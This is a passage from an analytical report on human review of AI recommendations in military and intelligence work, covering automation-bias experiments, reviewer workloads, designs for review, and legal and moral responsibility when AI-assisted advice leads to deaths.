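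The reviewer also needs information that doesn't depend on the tool's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI help for people checking facts, on items where the AI was fairly unsure. Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict was the only kind that raised accuracy when the AI was right, from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent, and did no harm when it was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with 308 people in which showing sources made them less likely to accept a language model's wrong answers. But a reviewer who sees only the four reports that the port tool cited still won't find Report E, about the navy's yearly exercise. To find it, the reviewer needs the full search results or a colleague who knows the port.

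Finally, reviewers must be able to refuse to sign without being penalized. The US Army's staff study is a good model for the right to refuse because it lets each section "nonconcur" in writing. Penalties are harder to remove because they are often informal. An officer who holds up a strike has to explain the delay the same day, while one who approves a bad recommendation may never hear about it. Superiors would have to treat a well-reasoned refusal as ordinary work even when the advice turns out to have been right. A reviewer who lacks any of these conditions can still sign and may still be blamed for errors.

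### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Patriot is a weapon, but part of its software has an advisory role because it classifies each object on the radar for the crew.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the units' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

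In the Tornado's case, the software labelled the plane as a missile heading for the battery, and the crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The system for identifying friendly aircraft should have provided a separate check, but it got no reply from the Tornado. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had little of the time, training or information they needed to review the software's classification.

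### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn tested for it with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they saw a partly hidden plane for 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds. They gave an answer, received advice they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

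People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little familiarity with AI therefore seems to make people defer more, while a lot makes them defer less. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how often people deferred, not how often they were wrong. The survey also dates from 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

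Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Their participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, 135 people tested in person reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, and 423 people tested online did so 67.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy in the rounds where the robot disagreed fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in person and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online.

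A robot that gave its verdicts in a plain text box still changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time, so it didn't need to seem human to influence them. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model real military targeting. Participants could not look at the marked image again, whereas a targeting officer can usually ask for another picture.

The best recent evidence on language models is *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants attempted reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and most could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8 per cent right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate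 and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. People with the assistant were also more confident than those working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered their accuracy, but they followed faulty advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3 against 74.6 per cent). More time alone is therefore unlikely to stop a reviewer from following faulty advice that they have no particular reason to doubt.

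### From volunteers to trained staff

These participants were mostly members of the public, with no training for the task and nothing at stake. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also been to university and were no older than 25. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

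Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the AI was described as extensively tested. The description made little difference to how often the matched members of the public switched.

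Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training against automation bias could work. It could, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to training. They had volunteered, knew more about AI to begin with, and took the test three years after the public did.

Another group of cadets was easier to sway. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. About 48 per cent changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 93 per cent of those changed it again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. The robot and the human had almost the same effect. The question had no correct answer. The study also had no comparison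 group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked repeatedly.

| Experiment | People | Rounds counted | Share who followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, in person | 135 | A random robot disagreed | 58% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 423 | A random robot disagreed | 67% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 238 with the assistant | They consulted a language model and it was wrong | 80% |
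| Kahn and colleagues, public | 702 | The AI was wrong | 18% (adjusted) |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 236 | The AI was wrong | 8% (adjusted) |

The task probably explains much of the spread. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, anyone could compare the plane with a guide on the screen. In the experiments with higher rates, participants either couldn't check or had a plausible wrong answer in front of them. A briefing note is more like those experiments, because the head of the naval desk can't see the port and "likely" is a plausible answer. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another, and reassuring results about aircraft may not apply to briefing notes either.

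The lay experiments are a good guide to the direction of the problem, but not to its size among professionals. Even cadets are still students, and career analysts may do better because they know their subject, or worse because they are tired and have seen the tool be right hundreds of times. The senior British officials in the Turing Institute's exercise were more suspicious of AI results than of other intelligence, but they knew researchers were watching.

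All these experiments test whether people accept something false. Kahn and colleagues point out that theirs couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. In the embassy case, a reviewer could have examined all three options carefully and still never thought of the hotel by the airport.

### A thousand recommendations a day

Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 AI recommendations a day and has 20 reviewers, each working ten hours. Without breaks, they have 12,000 minutes between them, or 12 minutes per recommendation. If 2 per cent are wrong, there are 20 errors a day. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors stop 12 and sign off on the other eight.

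In twelve minutes, a reviewer can read a short note and open two or three sources, but can't ask another agency whether two reports come from the same informant. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. American practice has five stages, from development to decision, so the same 20 people would have 2.4 minutes per stage. To keep twelve minutes for each stage, the headquarters would need 100 reviewers or a fifth as many recommendations.

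A more accurate tool doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors that reach the commander. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose the supplier halves the error rate to 1 per cent, cutting the tool's errors from twenty a day to ten, but the reviewers relax and catch only 20 per cent of them instead of 60. Eight errors a day would still reach the commander, as many as before.

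### Designs for review and what they cost

To make review more than a formality, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the tool's. The head of the naval desk would read the six reports, write "40 per cent", and only then see the tool's 70. The gap would prompt a discussion, and if the head signed the note anyway, an investigator could see the change of mind. This doesn't prevent deference, however. Holbrook's participants all recorded a judgement first, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. The method probably works best combined with the finding from *Human-AI Complementarity*, so that reviewers see the evidence first and the verdict last. If the extra reading takes eight minutes per recommendation, it adds 133 hours a day to the 200 that the reviewers have.

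Written reasons take less time, perhaps three minutes each, or 50 hours a day. They show an inquiry what the reviewer considered, but there is little evidence that they improve the decision. Tossell's cadets explained their choices in writing and shifted anyway. Prompts to think harder can even make people's judgment worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested such prompts on people using AI for writing tasks. People prompted about the plan's assumptions were worse at judging whether the AI's work contained errors than people given no prompt, while those asked "what if" questions did best. Most of the differences in how often people missed errors were small enough to be due to chance. A reviewer in a hurry can also paste in the tool's reasoning, so the form should ask for something the tool didn't supply, such as a fact that would have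 led the reviewer to refuse.

An agency can also plant false recommendations among the real ones, tell reviewers straight after each decision whether they caught one, and remove the false ones before they reach a commander. Airport security services already do something similar by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The nearest evidence is Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the others. Even with the money and feedback, they followed most of the faulty advice, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

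Planting 20 errors a day would take up four hours of the reviewers' time in total. It would also let the agency measure how good its reviewers are, which it can't do with real recommendations whose correct answer is unknown. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people follow, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that they don't. The agency could measure overreliance with planted errors and underreliance with recommendations it knows to be sound.

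Measured catch rates take time to become reliable. If each reviewer gets one planted error per day, the measured rate for someone who truly catches 60 per cent will typically be off by about 11 percentage points after 20 days. The agency could judge the whole group within two weeks but should be slow to judge individuals.

Tracking how often reviewers disagree with the tool takes almost no effort, because software can count it. Each of the 20 reviewers sees 50 recommendations a day and, at the error rates above, would reject 0.6 of them on average. A day without a rejection is no cause for concern, since about 55 per cent of days would have none. But if a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors sees 1,000 recommendations in a month, the chance of no rejections is less than one in 100,000. A month without any therefore means that either the tool is much better than the agency believes or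 the reviewer isn't reading the recommendations. Managers should use the rate to start a conversation with the reviewer but should not set a target, because reviewers can meet a target by rejecting good advice.

The agency can require a second review for grave decisions. If a headquarters sends its 50 gravest recommendations each day to a second person for 12 minutes each, the reviews take ten hours, or one reviewer's day. If errors are spread evenly, the first reviewer misses one error in this group every two and a half days. A second reviewer who also catches 60 per cent of errors would reduce that to about one every six days.

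The calculation depends on the second reviewer making different mistakes from the first. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the reviewers all relied on the same databases. Long use of the same tool may also lead reviewers to make the same mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after its help ended. The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence without the first reviewer's verdict and, if possible, come from a team that doesn't use the tool.

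| Design | Evidence that it improves decisions | Extra time per day, with 200 hours available |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Weak alone, better if the reviewer sees the evidence before the verdict | 133 hours |
| Written reasons | Weak, but useful to an inquiry | 50 hours |
| Planted errors with feedback | Fairly good, from puzzles with pay and feedback | 4 hours |
| Tracking disagreement | None directly, but it can expose reviewers who sign everything | Almost none |
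| Second review of the 50 gravest | Depends on the reviewers being independent | 10 hours |

No headquarters would have time to do all of this for every recommendation, but one could require a prior judgement and written reasons for only the 50 most serious, which would take about nine hours. Adding the second reviews and the planted errors would bring the total to 23 hours and reduce the other reviewers' time per recommendation from 12 minutes to between ten and eleven, which seems reasonable.

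### When people reject good advice

People also err by rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The system's recorded data also showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

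The experiment by Kahn and colleagues seems to show that aversion is the more common error. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers counted 1,592 rounds for the public, about as many as 702 people would produce in five easy rounds each if the AI advised them 45 per cent of the time. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, and someone who was already right and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

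A reviewer who learned to distrust every AI recommendation would lose the benefit of the accurate ones. Shaw and Nave's participants did far better with an accurate assistant than without one. Feedback seems a better remedy than general warnings, because participants given feedback in their third experiment accepted more right answers (92.2 against 87.6 per cent) and rejected more wrong ones.

At the headquarters with 1,000 recommendations a day, 980 are right. If the reviewers mistakenly reject 5 per cent of those, they lose 49 good recommendations to stop 12 bad ones. Leaving aside the staff's time, the review is worth having only if acting on a bad recommendation does at least four times as much harm as dropping a good one. That is easily true of a proposed strike on a building that may be full of civilians. It may well be false for a warning that a missile is heading for a crowded base,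 because a false alarm sends people to the shelters for an hour, while rejecting a true warning leaves them unsheltered when the missile arrives.

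## Who answers for an error

Some bad advice gets past even a careful reviewer, and people may die because of it. Suppose that on the twelfth day of the embassy case, two diplomats and a local driver try to reach the airport by a back road, and militia fighters kill all three. An inquiry establishes these facts:

- The supplier had warned in its release notes that the translation software was less reliable on lengths of time in one regional dialect.
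- The service's testers ran 1,000 sample calls, and 98 per cent came out right. They didn't report results by dialect.
- The official who approved the software required a linguist to check any phrase that a key judgement depended on. Nobody put this rule in the analysts' guidance.
- The team that runs the archive dropped the dialect labels when it loaded the calls.
- The analyst read the translation, and a manager approved the assessment along with twenty others that day. Neither asked for a linguist.

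Who is responsible depends on the kind of responsibility in question.

| Kind | What it requires | Who judges | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Some control over the act, and knowledge of the facts or a failure to find them out | Anyone | Blame |
| Political | Holding the office | Parliament, Congress, voters | Criticism, loss of office |
| Disciplinary | Breach of a duty of the job; carelessness is often enough | Employer or commander | Reprimand, lost clearance, dismissal |
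| Criminal | A forbidden act with the state of mind the law specifies, often intent or knowledge | Criminal court or court martial | Prison, fine |
| Civil (negligence) | A duty of care, a careless breach, and harm of a foreseeable kind that the breach caused | Civil court | Compensation |
| State | Conduct by a state's officials or forces that breaches international law, usually without proof of fault | Other states, international courts | Reparation |

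The foreign minister is politically responsible for the deaths even before anyone has heard of the translation. Criminal charges are unlikely, because nobody intended harm or knew it was coming. State responsibility would arise if the same kind of error led the defence staff to bomb another country's embassy. After it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States agreed to pay $28 million to China for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, although no court had convicted anyone.

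### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. If an ordinary machine behaves as its operating manual describes, the operator answers for the result. Otherwise, the manufacturer does. Matthias argues that responsibility can't be assigned this way when a machine keeps learning, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict its behaviour. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in a building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

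In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers can't predict what a learning system will choose, and if they disclosed that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. The commander also accepted a risk, as with long-range artillery, but the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

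Sparrow thinks a version of the problem remains when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may rely on a computer that marks other aircraft as friend or foe, and if the label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. Similarly, the foreign minister had several options and the authority to evacuate, but lacked the crucial fact.

Ministers have always depended on advisers, and few people thought this left a gap in responsibility. When a human analyst misreports a call, part of the responsibility moves from the minister to the analyst. Software can't take on that part, so any gap with AI advice is limited to the adviser's share. The issue is whether some other person or organisation can fairly take it.

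It is usually possible to hold someone responsible for a translation model's error. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while they work, but a translation model normally stays fixed between updates, so the service can test the version its analysts use. Anyone who read the release notes could have predicted that some calls would go wrong, even though nobody could have predicted that this one would. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that the law requires only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happened. They also cite a 2024 Canadian case that an airline lost after arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

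An official deciding whether to use translation software, and which results a linguist must check, needs to know its error rate because those decisions cover thousands of translations. Matthias dismisses error rates as an answer because a high success rate guarantees nothing in a single case, which is true for the person reading one translation.

Matthias also rejects the remedy of having an expert verify the machine's output, because people build such machines for situations where no expert is available. For intelligence work, this is partly right. A service whose linguists listened to all 900 calls wouldn't need the software, but the assessment depended on one call, which a linguist could have checked in ten minutes.

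In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This works for political responsibility, where holding the office is enough. It would be a poor reason to imprison someone, because accepting responsibility in advance doesn't give a person knowledge of the error or control over it.

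Nobody is to blame for an error when competent testing would have missed the fault and no further check was reasonable. Matthias accepts that societies already live with such cases. If a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and taxes or insurance spread the cost. Accountability in Bovens's sense is still possible, because an official who did nothing wrong can be made to explain what happened.

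### Many hands

Responsibility is hard to assign in the embassy case because many people contributed to the error. The testers, the approving official, the archive team, the analyst and the manager could each have stopped it, so each can blame the others.

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) rejected the usual answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, explains that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are all equally guilty or all equally excused, whatever each of them did. A leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for other causes often stops there.

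Thompson recommends describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody in the service caused "the embassy deaths", but a particular person failed to pass the linguist rule to the analysts. Thompson would also limit ignorance as an excuse. Officials don't have to foresee a specific mistake, but they should expect common kinds of mistakes and take precautions. The manager couldn't have known that this call was mistranslated, but knew that translations go wrong and that busy people skip checks.

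Even when blame is divided fairly, the harm may be out of proportion to anything that anyone did. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers, who monitor how the parts of the organisation fit together and change them when necessary. If the same failure happens again, investigators will know whom to blame. Thompson admits that overseers add to the number of people involved, but their duties are more precisely defined.

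Thompson's main example of what to avoid is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The commission complained in its report that "information was not shared", so a reader who wants to redesign the agencies can't tell who should have shared it. Thompson also doubts that this restraint won the commission much influence in Congress. That seems too harsh, since within five months of the report Congress had created the post of director of national intelligence, one of the commission's main proposals.

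### The nearest human operator

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the human operator, even though the operator had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the reactor core, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. The operators did make mistakes, but the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes, and the designers had left out the display. Newspapers nevertheless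 blamed the accident on "human error". *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the same argument about medical AI, where a nurse takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's bad recommendation while the provider disclaims responsibility for harm.

Elish chose these accidents as illustrations, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Four experiments by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, come closer to testing it. About 1,800 participants in total read about a bank team that had made a harmful mistake, with no indication of which member was at fault. They gave a person 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they were judging themselves. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI has less freedom to act than people do.

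Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27 to 73 per cent of those cases, depending on the counting method, some of the blame moved to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed the system.

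*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), an experiment on advice, found a much smaller effect. When someone followed selfish advice, observers held a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI adviser (37.8 against 35.7), but they punished the person who took the advice about equally in both cases. Using an AI adviser may therefore shift a little responsibility to the decision-maker, but not enough to affect punishment.

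Operators' sense of responsibility depends partly on the choices they have. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone while an AI blocked some of the six possible actions. People who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than people who could select two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. All participants could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. A planning tool that recommends a single option may therefore weaken a commander's sense of responsibility, even if the commander is formally free to refuse.

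None of these participants was judging an intelligence service, and intelligence services have a mixed history of accountability. The CIA punished seven people over the Belgrade bombing, while the inquiries into the Iraq estimate had no power to discipline anyone. To avoid blaming no one or blaming the wrong person, an inquiry should ask what each person could have done with the time, information and authority they had.

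### The candidates

| Person | What they control | What they could know | Possible sanction | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The wording, and which sources to open | That software translated the call, but not the dialect or the linguist rule | Reprimand, loss of post | Followed the guidance |
| Reviewing manager | Whether the assessment goes out | That the main judgement depended on one call | Reprimand, lost promotion | Had twenty other products to approve |
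| Commander or minister | The decision, and the questions they ask | What the assessment and briefings contained | Loss of command or office | Reasonably relied on official advice |
| Agency head | Budget, staffing and internal rules | Error rates and workloads, if staff report them | Dismissal | Can't supervise every tool |
| Official who approved the system | Whether and for what purpose the agency uses it | The supplier's warning and the test results | Discipline, loss of the power to approve | Set a sensible condition |
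| Testers | What they test and report | That the sample mixed several dialects | Discipline, or a contract penalty for an outside firm | Ran the tests the agency asked for |
| Data owners | Labels, versions and access | That the dialect labels were missing | Discipline | Nobody told them the labels mattered |
| Supplier | The model, its updates and its warnings | The weakness with lengths of time | Damages, loss of the contract | Disclosed the weakness |

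The analyst was less careless than they first appear, because the screen showed neither the dialect nor the linguist rule. The approving official is more open to blame, because they knew about the weakness and wrote a rule but didn't make sure it reached anyone. The testers are harder to defend if they also read the release notes, because a competent tester who had read them would have counted the results for that dialect separately.

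The manager's defence depends on what the manager did about the workload. If the manager had written to the agency head that twenty approvals a day left no time to read sources, much of the responsibility would move to the agency head, who could not easily claim ignorance of the problem. A manager who signed without comment would keep most of it. Managers therefore have good reason to report such a workload in writing.

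### Commanders and ministers

Commanders answer for their own orders. "Command responsibility" is narrower, and means criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable if three conditions hold:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
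2. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it to the authorities.

Prosecutors face a harder test for civilian superiors, such as most ministers. The text in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)* requires that the superior knew, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that subordinates were committing crimes or about to commit them. The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control.

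The Yugoslavia tribunal, in a ruling that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, based the doctrine of command responsibility on a superior's power to control what subordinates do. A commander who knew a crime was coming and let it happen can't make up for it by punishing the culprits afterwards. In *Command responsibility*, the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly writes that superiors must take "all feasible measures within their power" and may face disciplinary as well as criminal penalties if they fail to.

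An honest mistake based on bad advice doesn't normally meet the conditions for command responsibility, because no subordinate has committed a crime. The software doesn't count as a subordinate either, because a military court can't try it. In October 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that the strike was unintentional.

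Command responsibility could still apply to the way a headquarters uses AI. If a commander learned that officers were approving an AI tool's targets despite knowing that some of the targets were civilians, and the commander did nothing, the use of the tool would be no defence. States must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces and prosecute where appropriate, with no time limit, according to the ICRC's *Penal repression of violations of IHL* (2026).

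Under ministerial responsibility, a political convention of parliamentary systems such as Britain's, ministers must explain to parliament what their departments do, including things they didn't know about, and put right what went wrong. In 1954 the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, set out the British version, under which ministers must defend officials who followed orders or policy and accept responsibility for officials' minor mistakes. They don't have to defend reprehensible conduct they didn't know about, but must still account for it to Parliament.

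The convention doesn't oblige a minister to resign over a department's error. Lord Carrington resigned as British foreign secretary in 1982 after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, although an official review later found that the government couldn't have had earlier warning. Other ministers have stayed on after worse mistakes, because resignation depends mostly on whether they keep the support of the prime minister and their party. In the embassy case, the minister may keep the job by saying "I relied on the assessment", but would still have to explain why it was wrong. American cabinet secretaries have no equivalent duty to resign or defend their staff. They answer to the president, and Congress can question or impeach them.

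### Suppliers

Suppliers know the most about what their models get wrong, but victims have little legal recourse against them. The first limit is the contract. The US government's standard terms for commercial products have long included a warranty that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, but they exclude consequential damages, meaning the losses that follow from a defect. The service could therefore demand a working translation tool, but probably couldn't recover its losses from the three deaths. An agency can negotiate better terms, such as requiring the supplier to report newly discovered faults within days, keep old versions of the model and give evidence to inquiries.

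The driver's family has no contract with the supplier, so they would have to sue over negligence or a defective product. American courts have been wary of such claims when the defect is false information. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled that a publisher wasn't liable to two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on its mushroom encyclopedia. The court distinguished earlier cases that treated faulty aeronautical charts as defective products. Translation software seems closer to a chart, since people use it as a tool, but a supplier could argue that it is more like a book.

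Suppliers to the US military also have the government contractor defence. In 1983, a Marine helicopter crashed off the Virginia coast, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that a supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

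1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that choosing a military design is a policy decision for which nobody can sue the government, and that contractors would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government. The third condition rewards suppliers for disclosing faults, but it covers only faults they actually know about, so it gives them no reason to look for more.

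The translation company would meet the third condition because of its release notes. It would probably fail the first if the service had bought an ordinary commercial model, since no official would have specified how the model should handle lengths of time. NSPM-11 requires suppliers to get government approval for material changes, which could strengthen their position because each approval would look like an approved specification. But an appeals court held in 1989, in *Trevino v. General Dynamics*, that a rubber stamp doesn't count as approval. If an agency signs off on updates without studying them, its approval might therefore not protect the supplier, but the agency could still share the blame for a bad update.

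Suing the government is harder still. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits over the negligence of American officials, but not over injuries in a foreign country, wartime combat or policy choices. It also excludes claims of misrepresentation, and the Supreme Court held in 1961 that these include claims over carelessly false information. Much bad advice is therefore outside the act even when the injury happens in the United States. Since 1950, the court has also barred members of the armed forces from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. Britain is somewhat more open to such claims. In 2013, its Supreme Court let soldiers and their families pursue claims over training and equipment, and said that immunity for combat decisions should be narrow. In both countries, secrecy can keep the evidence out of open court.

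A supplier's share of responsibility also depends on how much control it keeps. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list five ways suppliers can shape military decisions without holding command. They can restrict uses, change the model, threaten to withdraw it, or leave customers unable to see why it behaved as it did. Fifth, staff may gradually adapt their expectations to what one product will do.

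The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was mainly about the company's restrictions on use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It followed a July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for national security, according to Wei and Shu.

Critics of such limits argue that an elected government should decide how its forces use a lawful tool. A company can reply that it shouldn't have to supply a model for work it considers unsafe or wrong. Either way, whoever decides how the model may be used should be responsible for that decision. A supplier that can veto a use shares responsibility for the uses it allows, and a government that insists on all lawful uses takes on that share. The supplier still has to disclose the faults it knows about, because the government doesn't learn of them by gaining control over the model's use. Anthropic's two limits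 didn't concern the accuracy of advice, so a mistranslated call would raise the same questions with or without them.

Responsibility also depends on who controls updates. Suppose the translation company had found a fix for the dialect problem in May, asked permission to install it, and received no answer before the deaths in July. The officials who didn't answer would be mainly to blame if the company had explained the danger. If it had described the fix as routine maintenance, most of the blame would stay with the company. Wei and Shu want the state to control model versions, logs and final approvals itself. This would make it easier to change suppliers, but the state could no longer blame a supplier for failures in those functions.

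### Four ways to divide responsibility

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. An agency could also name an owner for each system, as Australia's civilian policy does. In the embassy case, investigators could then ask the translation software's owner on the first day of the inquiry what had happened to the linguist rule.

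The danger is that the owner officially takes the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. British rules on public spending suggest a safeguard. A department's accounting officer, normally its most senior civil servant, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money, but can refuse to approve improper spending unless the minister directs it in writing. If the minister does so, responsibility passes to the minister. An owner with a similar right could suspend the software or demand a written order to keep it running.

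Responsibility can be divided by function. For example, the supplier answers for disclosing faults, the testers for coverage, and the data team for labels. This is the fairest way to assign blame, since it matches what people control, but failures often happen between functions. The linguist rule never got from the official who wrote it to whoever updates the analysts' guidance, and each could reasonably have thought it was the other's job to pass it on.

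A similar approach to compensation is already law in Colorado. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, in certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions, a 2026 act assigns developers and deployers their relative shares of fault. Suppose a court valued the loss to the driver's family at $500,000 and assigned 80 per cent of the fault to the state and 20 per cent to the supplier. If the state is immune and each party pays only its own share, the family gets $100,000. Under pure joint and several liability, the family could collect the full $500,000 from the supplier, including $400,000 for the state's share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow version of this rule for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

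Under **strict institutional liability**, the service would pay for harm caused by errors in its advice, even if no one had been careless. The driver's family would only have to show that the mistranslation contributed to the death, so they wouldn't need secret files to prove who was negligent. But having to pay for errors would give the service a reason not to look for them. Taxpayers would also fund the payments, so managers would feel little pressure unless the money came out of the service's own budget. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for AI agents could deter organisations from using them if there is no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

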